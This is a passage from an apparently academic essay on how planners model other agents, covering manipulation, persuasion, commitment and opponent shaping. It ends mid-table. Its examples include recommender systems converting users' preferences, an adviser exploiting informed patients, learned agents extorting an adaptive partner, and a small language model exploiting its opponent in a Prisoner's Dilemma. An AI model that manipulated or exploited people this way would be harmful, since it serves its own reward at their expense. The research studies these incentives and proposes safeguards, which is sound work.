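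The model of Bob correctly predicts his reactions, including the change in his preferences, and Bob follows the same rule throughout if his cognitive state counts as one of the rule's inputs. The adviser's fixed-policy model, by contrast, failed because patients changed their rule in a way it couldn't predict. Manipulation can succeed because a model predicts people well, so a more accurate model makes the problem worse if the objective stays the same.

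Could a better objective solve it? Carroll and colleagues compare eight, and find that each one either rewards influence that people may not want or rules out nearly all influence. Six of them are:

| Whose preferences evaluate each step | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at that moment | The system converts Bob if it plans far enough ahead |
| The person's at the end | The system converts Bob even if it plans only one step ahead |
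| The person's at the start | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one, even against his later wishes |
| Those the person would have had without the system | The system can't help people improve on how they would have changed anyway |
| The person's now, with the future ignored | The system recommends clickbait, which pleases at once and costs trust later |
| All the preferences the person could come to have, each of which must find the policy at least as good as inaction | In Bob's case, only inaction qualifies |

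Respecting people's initial preferences can lead a system to change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but becoming one would make him hate it. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though this is a loss of 10 per step by his new standards.

Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematical structure can describe influence that seems welcome. One could replace Bob with a person who dislikes exercise and would come to love it. The states, probabilities and rewards could be identical, yet most people would judge the two cases differently. If so, no test that uses only those quantities can identify manipulation. The modeller would have to add information, perhaps about how the change came about or whether the person could still reconsider. Philosophers who look at the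 history of a desire, or at responsiveness to reasoning, ask for the same information.

The model also assumes that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning and that the designer already knows how people's preferences change. It has no direct way to express what people think about being influenced. For example, Bob can't use his rating of a video to say how he feels about becoming the kind of person who likes it.

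*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* suggests asking people such questions directly. A social network could ask users how much time they would like to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. This puts Frankfurt's desires about desires into practice, so the old objection still applies. Bob the conspiracy theorist would approve of what he has become, so his approval afterwards can't settle the matter. His refusal beforehand is better evidence, because the system hasn't yet influenced him. But people who dread therapy or a difficult book would also refuse beforehand, and some would later be glad that somebody talked them into it.

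## What must a coarse model keep about other agents?

No planner can model everybody in full. The details it can safely leave out depend on what the model will be used for. Judging whether people consent or are being manipulated usually takes more detail than predicting what they will do.

### A ladder of detail

The adviser could model its patients at four levels of detail. The simplest model keeps only a distribution of actions, such as "30% of patients take the treatment". A more detailed one keeps a rule for how patients react to events, such as "accept when advised". The third, a response function, gives the rule that patients would adopt under each policy the adviser might openly follow. For example, if the adviser recommends the treatment to everyone it suits and to a share *q* of everyone else, patients accept when advised if *q* is below 3/7 and decline if it is above. A full account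 also explains why patients adopt these rules, by including their payoffs, what they know, and a rationality relation, such as best response, that links their payoffs and knowledge to a choice of rule.

Each model follows from a more detailed one. Solving the full account for every possible policy gives the response function, evaluating that function at the current policy gives the rule, and averaging the rule over patients gives the 30% share. A coarser model doesn't determine the more detailed one, because many rules fit the same share and many sets of payoffs fit the same rule.

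A response function can predict what happens when the adviser announces a new policy, but not when something else changes. Suppose the side effects get worse, so that an unsuitable treatment costs a patient 20 instead of 10. Accepting is now worthwhile only if the treatment suits more than two thirds of the people advised to take it, which requires *q* to be below 3/14, or about 21%. The full account gives this new limit, but the response function still gives 43% because it describes what patients did under the old payoffs.

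People can also have the same response function for different reasons. Patients in two towns might change their rule at the same value of *q*, but in one town they work out for themselves when to stop accepting the treatment, while in the other the mayor works it out and everybody obeys.

| What the model keeps | Prediction | Consent | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of actions | How many people will act, while nothing they react to changes | Nothing | Nothing |
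| Rule that reacts | Effects of single actions and secret changes of policy | Whether refusing would prevent the treatment, if the decision stays in the model | How people react to a message, but not why |
| Response function | Effects of announced changes of the planner's policy | Whether people would still agree if they knew the policy | Whether the influence would survive discovery |
| Goals, information and rationality | Effects of new payoffs, information and laws as well | Which reasons led to the agreement, and what refusing would have cost | Whether the influence changed what people know, what they want or how they decide, if the model allows these to change |

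Even the full account lacks the moral baseline that separates a threat from an offer.

### A summary that responds as people would

The adviser's fixed-policy model is an exact abstraction for secret changes of policy but not for public ones. To cover public changes, the allowed interventions must include changes to mechanism variables, such as the adviser's policy or the patients' payoffs. After each change, the agents must choose their rules again before the modeller summarises the result:

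$$\tau\big(P_{S(M;\,m)}\big) = P_{S(M^*;\,\omega(m))} \quad\text{for every allowed change } m.$$

Here *M* is the detailed game, *M*\* is the coarse one, *m* is a change to one or more mechanism variables, and *ω*(*m*) is its translation. *S* is the set of ways everyone's rules can settle after the change. The responses in the coarse model must therefore match a summary of the responses in the detailed one.

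*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) defines this condition as a mechanised abstraction. Earlier theories of causal abstraction had mostly left out decision-makers. If no mechanism responds to any other, a mechanised abstraction reduces to an ordinary causal abstraction that also covers soft interventions.

Both sides of the equation are sets, because a game can have several equilibria. In a standard example, a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other football. In equilibrium, both go to the opera, both go to the football, or each picks their own favourite with probability 2/3. A coarse model might record only whether they meet. They always meet in the first two equilibria, and meet with probability 2 × (2/3 × 1/3) = 4/9 in the third. The coarse model must therefore give both 1 and 4/9 as possible probabilities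 of meeting.

Summaries of mechanisms can fail in the same way as total cholesterol. Suppose the honest adviser's clinic introduces a fee that averages 6 per treatment. If everyone pays 6, accepting is still worth 10 − 6 = 4 to a patient whom the treatment suits, and uptake stays at 0.3. If half the patients pay 12 and the rest pay nothing, those who would pay 12 decline, and uptake falls to 0.15. A coarse model with a variable for the average fee can't predict both results. A model with a variable for the share of patients whose fee exceeds 10 can, although it is no more detailed. The summary must keep whatever the patients' response depends on.

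The modeller must still decide which changes to allow. The adviser's fixed-policy model satisfies the condition for every *q* below 3/7, since patients keep their old rule there. Jørgensen and colleagues put almost no general restrictions on how to translate changes, and argue that any others must come from the context. A planner that might one day recommend the treatment to half of the people it doesn't suit needs to allow for that change when it chooses a model.

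Jørgensen and colleagues also test how well a single coarse agent can stand in for many detailed ones. In their simulation, 1,000 citizens of five countries vote on how much their country should pollute. A tax or a campaign then changes what some citizens want. The coarse model treats each country as one agent with its own payoffs, and a neural network learns how changes in the citizens' preferences change the country's preferences. The baseline assumes that pollution stays the same.

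| How each country decides | Coarse model's error compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, in which people pay for the effect of their vote on others | 95.0% smaller |
| Median vote | 88.6% smaller |
| One citizen, picked at random, decides | 9.3% larger |

Whether a group responds like one agent therefore depends on how its members reach decisions. Even when the coarse model predicts pollution well, it has no variable for the citizens who voted against the result. A modeller who cares about individual refusals has to include them in the summary.

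Leaving out detail can also make a fixed rule look like a response. Suppose patients always follow the rule "accept if advised and in pain", and the coarse model leaves out pain. If the adviser begins to recommend the treatment to people who aren't in pain, a smaller share of the advised patients accept, which looks like a loss of trust. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that variables whose rules never change can't combine into an agent that changes its rule, if the summary preserves everything their decisions depend on and every change in the coarse model corresponds to one in the detailed model.

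### Related theories that keep the rules fixed

Changing the rule an agent follows is a soft intervention, and soft interventions can be hard to translate into a coarse model. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (Massidda, Geiger and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with whole numbers, where the coarse model records only whether each number is even. Two of the numbers are never both odd, and the intervention sets a third number to their sum. The coarse version of this rule could make the third number even only when the other two are both even, or only when they are both even or both odd. These versions differ only when both numbers are odd, which never happens, so the model's behaviour can't show which is right.

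Massidda and colleagues solve this by requiring the two models to agree even about combinations that never arise. This matters for agents because, in the job market example, a firm's rule for graduates has no effect while nobody studies but determines the outcome as soon as somebody gets a degree. Their theory doesn't let an intervention give a rule new inputs, so it doesn't cover telling patients whether the treatment suits them. It also doesn't let one rule change in response to another.

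Most useful summaries lose something that matters. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) shows how to reason with such summaries anyway. In its example, claims succeed with probability 0.9 under one cheap insurance plan and 0.1 under another, so "buy a cheap plan" has no single effect. The paper treats it as a lottery between the two plans. One company sells the good cheap plan four times as often as the bad one, so its customers' claims on cheap plans succeed with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

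But the odds in this lottery depend on what the company chooses to sell. If a law made everyone buy a cheap plan, the company might start selling more of the bad one, and 0.74 would be too high. Treating the lost detail as chance is safe only if nobody would choose it differently after the intervention.

Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, connect causal models to strategies more directly by turning a causal model into a game in which each agent chooses the value of its own variable. They prove that a group's actions caused an outcome exactly when the group had a strategy to prevent it, provided everyone else acts as the causal model prescribes. In their example, a driving assistant brakes for an obstacle while the human driver is distracted. The braking prevents a collision, because the car would crash if the assistant kept going and the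 driver stayed distracted.

This is a sensible way to assign responsibility for a single journey. It doesn't predict what would happen if the manufacturer removed the assistant, because drivers who knew they had no assistant might pay more attention.

### Which variables hide an agent?

A variable such as "waiting time" may look like a fact of nature even though somebody controls it. Kenton and colleagues turn their definition of an agent into an experimental test. In the example of the mouse on the ice, the mouse initially slips a quarter of the time, the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the mouse goes right.

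1. Make the ice worse, so that the mouse slips three quarters of the time, and let it learn this. Going right now finds the cheese with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3, and going left finds it with probability 0.7. The mouse starts going left, so its rule responds to the ice.
2. Put the ice back as it was and move the cheese to the left. The mouse again starts going left, so its rule also responds to the location of the cheese.
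3. Make the chance of getting cheese the same wherever the mouse ends up. Changes to the ice now make no difference to its rule, so it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese.
4. Make the mouse's position independent of its choice. Its rule no longer responds to anything, so it had been responding because of what its choices achieve.

The mouse must have a chance to learn about each change. In practice, a change to a mechanism lasts through many trials, but a change made in a single trial after the mouse has finished learning gives it no time to adapt.

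The result of the test can therefore depend on how long it lasts, because a thermostat or a frozen policy can't adapt, but the thermostat's designers and the policy's training process can. A planner should consider what could respond during the time it expects to keep its own policy. Someone renting a flat for a month can treat the thermostat as fixed, but a heater manufacturer has to allow for designers changing it.

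If a model leaves out a decision, the variables that decision affects can look like decisions. For example, if a waiting time changes whenever a clinic changes its fees, the model might be missing a receptionist whose decisions affect the wait.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the method finds the right agents under several assumptions, including that agents play best responses, and they describe cases where it fails. If a person and a robot share a goal, the method identifies them as one agent. This would be a bad mistake in a model meant to determine whether the person agrees with what the robot does.

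The method can also miss an agent that benefits from its actions only when they change other agents' rules. Suppose diners choose a restaurant by its reputation and can't see how carefully the kitchen is working that day. While the diners' rule stays fixed, extra care brings in no extra money, so the method treats the kitchen's care as part of the environment, even though the kitchen may be working carefully to protect its reputation.

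An ordinary diagram can hide an important influence between mechanisms. To stop recommendation systems from manipulating their users, researchers had proposed rewarding the systems for *predicted* clicks, based on a model of the user's original opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that the proposal's safety depends on where the predictions come from. If they come from data on people whose opinions changed after they saw recommendations, the way people change affects the predictions, which in turn affect the system's policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that an ordinary diagram is a reliable guide to incentives only if the mechanisms of non-decision variables don't respond to other mechanisms.

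It is sometimes right to merge two agents into one. Many learning programs combine a "critic", trained only to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, with an "actor" that chooses actions based only on those predictions. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a one-step problem, a single agent that maximises reward is an exact abstraction of the pair. If a modeller treats the critic as an agent but the actor as a fixed mechanism, the standard test finds no incentive to influence the world, although the program as a whole has one.

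### More detail can make things worse

Poker has far too many situations to solve directly, so researchers who build poker programs have long used coarse models. They group similar hands together, solve the smaller game and play its solution in the real one. In *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, Waugh and colleagues (2009) found that finer groups can produce a worse strategy, one that is easier to exploit. They used a version of poker small enough that they could measure exactly how much a perfect opponent could win.

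Rock-paper-scissors shows how this can happen. Suppose a planner's model leaves out the opponent's option to play scissors, and the planner considers only rock and scissors for itself. The planner's best strategy in this reduced game is to play rock two thirds of the time and scissors one third. A real opponent can win an average of 1/3 of a point per round against that strategy.

If the planner can also consider paper, the solution becomes to play paper two thirds of the time and scissors one third, and the model predicts that the planner will *win* 1/3 of a point per round. But a real opponent can play scissors and win 2/3 of a point per round. The extra option has made the planner better at exploiting a weakness that exists only in its model.

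Waugh and colleagues also proved that this problem does not occur in two-player zero-sum games if the model includes all of the opponent's options. The value of the solved game is then the worst result the planner can get against any opponent, and giving the planner more options cannot lower it. A planner that refines its own choices while keeping a crude model of other agents has no such guarantee.

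In later work, starting with *Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds* (2014), Kroer and Sandholm show that an equilibrium of the coarse game, carried back to the full game, is close to an equilibrium there. They bound the gap by how much the situations that the modeller merged differ in their payoffs and probabilities. If a game has several equilibria, though, the bound doesn't show which one the other players will choose.

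### Reasons to stop at a simpler model

A full account of the other agents requires information that the modeller may have to guess. Suppose patients lose *L* from an unsuitable treatment. Patients who respond to reasons accept the treatment as long as 0.3 × 10 exceeds 0.7*qL*. If *L* is 100, they stop accepting once *q* reaches about 4%, but if *L* is 2, they accept whatever the adviser does. The record from the honest adviser fits both values equally well. If the modeller can't find out how much patients stand to lose, a response function measured in a similar town may be more reliable.

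Games also usually give everyone the same starting probabilities. Suppose patients wrongly believe that the treatment suits 60% of people. They all accept, even if the adviser openly recommends it to everybody, because accepting seems worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A full account that gives them the correct figure of 30% predicts an uptake of 0. The fixed-policy model correctly predicts 1, but only by luck.

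Modellers can also attribute reasons to behaviour that has none. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that any behaviour counts as a best response for an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, so calling something rational doesn't help predict its behaviour until the modeller specifies what it wants. A modeller who assumes the wrong goals or too much skill can do worse than one who copies people's habits. This happened in Overcooked to the programs that expected an ideal partner.

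Even when a model has the agents' goals right, the game between them can have many equilibria. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) describes a game in which one side tries to deter another from attacking, and finds eight Nash equilibria. In one of them, the deterring side sends an explicit warning if it is strong and a vague one if it is weak. A planner that needs a single forecast has to choose between the equilibria on other grounds, such as local custom, and past behaviour may be a good guide to that custom.

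A coarse model may also need to represent what the other agents believe about the planner. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) introduced interactive POMDPs to handle this. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a planning problem in which the agent can't see the whole state of the world.) In an interactive POMDP, the planner has beliefs about the world and about possible models of the other agents. Those models can include the agents' beliefs about the planner, including what it believes about them, and so on.

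The modeller makes the calculation possible by cutting off this regress at a chosen depth. Agents at the lowest level treat everybody else's actions as noise in the environment, so the method still relies on a fixed-policy model. The computation also grows quickly with the number of levels. A planner that considers *M* models at each of *l* levels has to solve on the order of *M<sup>l</sup>* single-agent problems, or about a thousand for ten models and three levels.

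The number of steps of reasoning that a model includes can also change its prediction. An adviser who thinks that patients comply by habit recommends the treatment to everybody and expects them all to take it. Patients who expect the adviser to do this decline the treatment, so an adviser who anticipates their reasoning expects nobody to take it. Including more steps helps only if the number matches how far the patients actually think ahead.

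### What does training teach a model about others' responses?

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it can make good decisions after any of a large set of changes to that environment. If its decisions are slightly worse than the best possible ones, the model may be slightly wrong, with an error that grows roughly in proportion to the shortfall. This result seems to support the hope a designer might have that a sufficiently capable system would learn how people respond without anyone building this into its model.

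The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. An experimenter applies one change with some probability and another change otherwise, then varies the probability until the agent switches decisions. Each switching point gives some information about the environment, and enough of them reveal the causal graph and its probabilities. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

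But the theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the payoff by changing the environment, such as a diagnosis. It doesn't cover a recommendation that a patient then accepts or declines, although Richens and Everitt expect they could extend the proof to such decisions. The changes also alter one variable's mechanism and leave the others as they were, but when patients adapt to a new policy, changing one mechanism changes another. Richens and Everitt note that many methods for learning causal structure assume independent mechanisms, which amounts to assuming that no agents are involved.

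A sequel drops the restriction on decisions that affect the environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue many different goals, each consisting of up to *n* steps. They prove that its policy contains a model of the environment's transition probabilities. For a transition with true probability *P*, the error in the model is at most

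$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}},$$

where δ now stands for the largest proportion by which the agent's success rate falls short of the best possible. If *P* is 0.5 and the agent always does as well as possible, being able to pursue goals of 51 steps guarantees an error of at most 0.1, and goals of 5,001 steps guarantee an error of at most 0.01. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not have a model at all.

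This theorem assumes that the transition probabilities never change, so it doesn't cover people who change their rules. It guarantees the model *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), which the folding formula also produces. An adviser could therefore become perfect at pursuing every possible goal while its policy stayed secret, and still not know what would happen if the policy became public.

Richens and colleagues also show that adapting to a new environment takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. When people respond to a planner's policies, announcing a new policy creates a new environment for the planner.

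Tests of learned models often don't measure this kind of knowledge. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) trains models on demonstrations by pairs of agents, in tasks such as giving way to each other or getting through a door. It then tests the models on new layouts, and in one case on a world where a familiar cue has a different meaning. The agents stay the same, so success wouldn't show that a model could predict how they would respond to a different partner.

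Some newer systems try to learn other agents' reasons. In *MetaMind*, Wang, Shelim and colleagues (2026) train an agent to infer its own goals and beliefs from its actions, where it can check the answers, and then to apply the same method to other agents. With limited training, it won simulated battles from the video game StarCraft 54% more often than earlier world models that also worked without central coordination. Modelling other agents as having goals can help with prediction.

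Wang and colleagues acknowledge that several combinations of goals and beliefs can usually explain the same behaviour. To narrow these down, the system checks whether the goals and beliefs it has inferred would lead it to take the same actions. This rules out explanations that don't fit the record but leaves false explanations that fit it, so the system couldn't distinguish whether the honest adviser's patients weigh the advice or comply by habit. To learn the difference from behaviour, a system would need examples in which an adviser's policy changed enough to matter and the patients knew of the change.

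## Does modelling people as decision-makers protect their choices?

An adviser with a fixed-policy model assumes that every patient complies out of habit. If the adviser instead knows that patients can weigh its advice, it has to give them some reason to accept it. This more accurate model steers the adviser away from a policy that patients would refuse, but it can still leave patients with none of the benefit.

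### The best policy against informed patients

Suppose the adviser now has a responsive model and announces its policy, so every patient knows it. It recommends the treatment to everyone it suits and to a share *q* of everyone else. The model correctly predicts that patients accept when advised as long as *q* is at most 3/7. (At exactly 3/7 they are indifferent, and we can assume they accept.) Within that range,

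$$\text{uptake} = 0.3 + 0.7q, \qquad \text{patient's average gain} = 0.3 \times 10 - 0.7q \times 10 = 3 - 7q.$$

The adviser earns 1 for each acceptance, so its best policy is *q* = 3/7. Uptake is then 0.6, twice the rate under honest advice, and patients gain 0 on average instead of 3. With no adviser, patients would decline the treatment, because it suits only 30% of people. They would also gain 0 in that case, so only the adviser benefits from its knowledge of who needs the treatment.

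*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives a courtroom example. A prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the facts, and a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, but must by law report the results in full. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor gets more convictions from one that incriminates all of the guilty and 3/7 of the innocent. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

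The prosecutor can't mislead a rational judge on average, so the judge's estimates of the chance of guilt must average 0.3 across all cases. But the prosecutor can choose how the estimates spread around that average. A conviction requires an estimate of at least 0.5, so an investigation can produce convictions in at most 60% of cases (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). An honest investigation makes the judge certain of guilt when the defendant is guilty, which is more certainty than a conviction requires.

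Kamenica and Gentzkow prove in general that, under the sender's best policy, people who take the action the sender likes least are certain that it is right for them, and people who remain uncertain are indifferent between two actions. If the adviser stays silent, its patients know for certain that the treatment doesn't suit them. If it recommends the treatment, they know only that the treatment has a 50% chance of suiting them.

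Patients know the adviser's policy and accept anyway, so it passes the acceptance-gap test for knowledge of that policy. But half of the patients who accept would refuse if they knew the facts of their own case.

### What does knowing the policy protect?

Knowing the policy does protect the patients from an average loss. When the adviser secretly recommended the treatment to everybody, the patients lost 4 each on average. Patients who know the policy can always ignore the advice and get 0, so no announced policy can push their average gain below 0.

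Patients are protected by their knowledge and their freedom to decline. The adviser's model doesn't provide this protection, and can even help the adviser decide when to keep patients ignorant. If the adviser secretly recommends the treatment to everybody, only the patients who find out decline. Under the best announced policy, 60% of patients take the treatment, so a selfish adviser does better with secrecy whenever fewer than 40% would find out.

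An announcement must also be believable. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender can't distort or conceal the results once they are known. An adviser that has announced *q* = 3/7 but can break its word would do better by recommending the treatment to everyone, and patients who foresee this will decline. The adviser therefore needs some way to bind itself, such as an outside audit.

Learning from experience can partly replace a binding promise. Suppose patients share a record of past treatments and take the treatment when advised to, as long as the record shows an average gain. The adviser is honest with the first 1,000 patients, 300 of whom take the treatment and gain a total of 3,000. It then recommends the treatment to everybody, at an average loss of 4 per patient, until the losses of 750 more patients have cancelled that gain. Over all 1,750 patients, uptake is 60% and the average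 gain is 0, the same as under the announced policy, but the early patients get all the gains and the later ones bear all the losses.

Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, find that how far a sender can exploit people depends on how those people learn. Some learners choose whatever has worked best on average so far. In one persuasion problem that Lin and Chen construct, a sender who changes its policy over time can get significantly more out of such learners than out of people who know its policy. More careful learners check, for each action they have chosen, that no other action would have done better on the occasions when they chose it. Against them, the sender's advantage over its best announced policy shrinks to zero as the interaction goes on. Earlier research on auctions and other games found that even careful learners can lose this protection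 if they have private information.

Second opinions don't necessarily protect patients from an adviser who knows about them. Suppose every patient can get one that catches half of the unsuitable cases and never gives a false alarm. If the adviser keeps *q* at 3/7, patients gain 1.5 on average. But if the adviser raises *q* to 6/7, 30% of patients still accept an unsuitable treatment, uptake is again 0.6, and the average gain is again 0. Second opinions help only if they catch more than 4/7 of unsuitable cases, because patients then gain even if the adviser recommends the treatment to everybody. An adviser who doesn't know how good the second opinions are may be able to find out. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) studies a sender who has to learn about such outside information only from receivers' actions.

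Self-interest is sometimes enough to make the adviser honest. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that full disclosure is best for a sender whose payoff is a convex function of the receiver's belief, which means that each equal increase in the receiver's confidence adds more to the payoff than the last. Suppose that patients who think the treatment suits them with probability μ accept it with probability μ². Honest advice makes 30% of patients certain that it suits them, so uptake is 0.3. With *q* = 3/7, 60% of patients have a belief of 0.5, and uptake is only 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. A selfish adviser with an accurate model of these patients would see that their caution makes honesty the better strategy, and would tell them the truth.

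### Committing to a policy

Mishra and colleagues represent commitment in a causal game as an intervention that fixes one agent's decision rule before the others choose theirs. In their game, a leader chooses between T and B, and a follower chooses between L and R. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays T | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

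Without commitment, the leader plays T, which is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower therefore plays L, so the leader gets 2 and the follower gets 1. If the leader publicly commits to B, the follower switches to R and both do better, with the leader getting 3 and the follower 2.

But the leader can do even better by committing to play T with probability 2/3 and B otherwise. The follower is then indifferent between L and R. If the follower plays R, the leader averages 3.67 and the follower averages 2/3, less than the follower would have got without any commitment. As with the patients, the leader gives the follower just enough reason to cooperate and keeps the rest of the gain.

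The benefit of committing depends on the follower knowing about the commitment. If the leader commits to B in secret, the follower still plays L and the leader gets only 1. (The paper gives 2 for this case, but its payoffs imply 1.) A planner that models the follower as having a fixed policy would never discover that committing helps the leader, because the follower in its model can't respond to the commitment.

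The same methods work for any aim. Mishra and colleagues imagine a sadistic designer who wants the two suspects in the Prisoner's Dilemma to spend as long as possible in prison. Both suspects already defect, so the designer can raise the sentence for mutual defection from two years each to almost five without giving either one a reason to stop defecting.

### Shaping what other agents learn

Machine-learning researchers have also built agents that influence how others learn. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced an early method known as LOLA. They objected that ordinary learning programs treat the other agent as a static part of the environment. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for two agents' policies, and *V*₁ and *V*₂ for their expected long-run payoffs. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to increase *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent instead tries to increase

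$$V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2), \qquad \text{where } \Delta\theta_2 = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2).$$

Δθ₂ is the step the other agent is about to take to improve its own payoff, and η is the size of the step. Since the direction of that step depends on θ₁, the first agent can choose a policy that leads the other to learn something useful to the first. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, an agent that copies its opponent's last move makes it profitable for the opponent to learn to cooperate.

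Two ordinary learners in this game usually learn to defect. Two LOLA agents learned to cooperate by playing tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other's last move. Each agent maximized only its own payoff. LOLA also earned more than an ordinary learner did, so adopting it was in each agent's own interest.

LOLA assumes the other agent is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return.

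A newer method needs no assumption about how the other agent learns. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents that read all the previous rounds of a 100-round game before each move. Half of an agent's games were against another learning agent, and half were against simple opponents that followed randomly chosen fixed rules. The agent had to work out during the game which kind of opponent it faced.

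The researchers then took the process apart:

1. An agent trained only against the simple opponents learned to identify each one's rule and play a best response within a single game.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, exploiting the first agent's readiness to adapt in order to push it into cooperating on unfair terms.
3. They trained two extortionate agents against each other. Each one's attempts to shape the other made both more cooperative.

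With the mixed training, agents went through all of this at once and ended up cooperating. When the researchers told them who their opponent was, or trained them only against each other, they ended up defecting.

The second step gives a reason to doubt that responsiveness protects people. The frozen agent was vulnerable because it adapted sensibly to whatever it faced. Extortion turned into cooperation only when both sides could extort, and a patient usually can't shape an adviser's policy the way the adviser can shape the patient's behaviour.

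*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested shaping with a small language model. An ordinary learner updated its policy after every 20-round game. The shaper updated its policy only after every five games, so its training rewarded it for how its play affected what the opponent learned. The table gives average payoffs per round after training.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
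|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, with the shaper's highest payoff for mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |
| Stag hunt, where both do best if they coordinate | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper kept its cooperation steady for a while to keep the opponent cooperating, then slowly withdrew it. The opponent ended up with far less than it would have got from mutual defection. When the researchers changed only the shaper's payoffs, so that it did best under mutual cooperation, the same method nearly tripled the opponent's payoff. The opponent learned the same way in both versions, and the shaper's goal determined whether shaping helped or hurt the opponent. These are small games with fixed moves, so they provide little evidence of how strong the effect would be among agents that can talk.

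Experimenters have steered people too. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* describes a competition in which algorithms tried to bias the choices of 3,521 participants. Each participant chose between two options 100 times and tried to collect as many rewards as possible. Both options carried 25 rewards, but an algorithm decided when each reward appeared. One algorithm placed the favoured option's rewards in a regular pattern and broke the pattern if the participant tried the other option. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) reports that the most successful approach relied on a quantitative model of how people choose. Participants gained nothing by preferring the favoured option, so the better model only helped to bias their choices.

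### Steering a group through one member

Steering is easier to defend when everybody wants the same thing and needs help to coordinate. A team can have several equilibria, some much better than others, and no member can reach a better one alone. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* how a designer can guide a whole team by influencing a single member. For example, it may be impossible to instruct every car at a junction, but one car that slows down at the right moment can set a pattern for the rest.

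The designer adds an extra input to one agent's decision, produced by a module that learns alongside the team. The researchers call this a pre-strategy intervention. It works by changing which combination of policies the agents settle on:

$$P(U = u^* \mid do(\sigma_{\text{pre}})) = \sum_{\sigma} P(U = u^* \mid \sigma)\, P(\sigma \mid do(\sigma_{\text{pre}})).$$

Here σ<sub>pre</sub> is the rule for the extra input, σ is a combination of the agents' policies, and *u*\* is the best possible total score for the team's task and an additional goal the designer chose. The module learns to make σ<sub>pre</sub> as likely as possible to lead to *u*\*.

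The researchers tested this in a navigation task and in Hanabi, a cooperative card game that players can win only by developing shared conventions. In Hanabi, the additional goal was to follow a particular human convention. Influencing one player was enough for the team to adopt it, and the team also scored higher than without the intervention. The method did better than existing methods that guide every agent at once, perhaps because it is hard to find goals for all of them that don't conflict.

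The other players share the team's score, so they benefit from this steering. But the designer chooses the convention, and the formula doesn't account for whether the other players would have chosen it. The method also requires the designer to know who influences whom, which is often hard to determine outside a game.

### Predicting influence without rewarding it

If accurate models make people easier to steer, a designer could try to keep the model accurate but remove the reward for steering. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a way to do this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world "delicate" if its desirable states are hard to specify and deliberately influencing it can easily cause harm. People's political beliefs are an example, because a designer may have no acceptable way to rank them and so can't simply reward a system for producing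 the right ones.

Let *a* be a plan, *ā* a default plan, and *Z* the delicate variable. Write *Z<sub>a</sub>* for the value that *Z* would take under the plan and *Z<sub>ā</sub>* for its value under the default. The ordinary score of a plan and its path-specific score are

$$\text{ordinary: } \mathbb{E}[U(a, Z_a)] \qquad\qquad \text{path-specific: } \mathbb{E}[U(a, Z_{\bar a})].$$

The planner can still predict how the plan would change *Z*, but it scores the plan as though this change would not happen. No path then leads from the plan through *Z* to the score, so the planner has no control incentive on *Z*.

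In the vaccine example, a leaflet that informs people and phone calls that make them feel guilty each raise uptake from 0.2 to 0.6. Suppose the designer treats people's guilt as delicate but not their understanding, and the default is to do nothing.

| Campaign | Actual uptake | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
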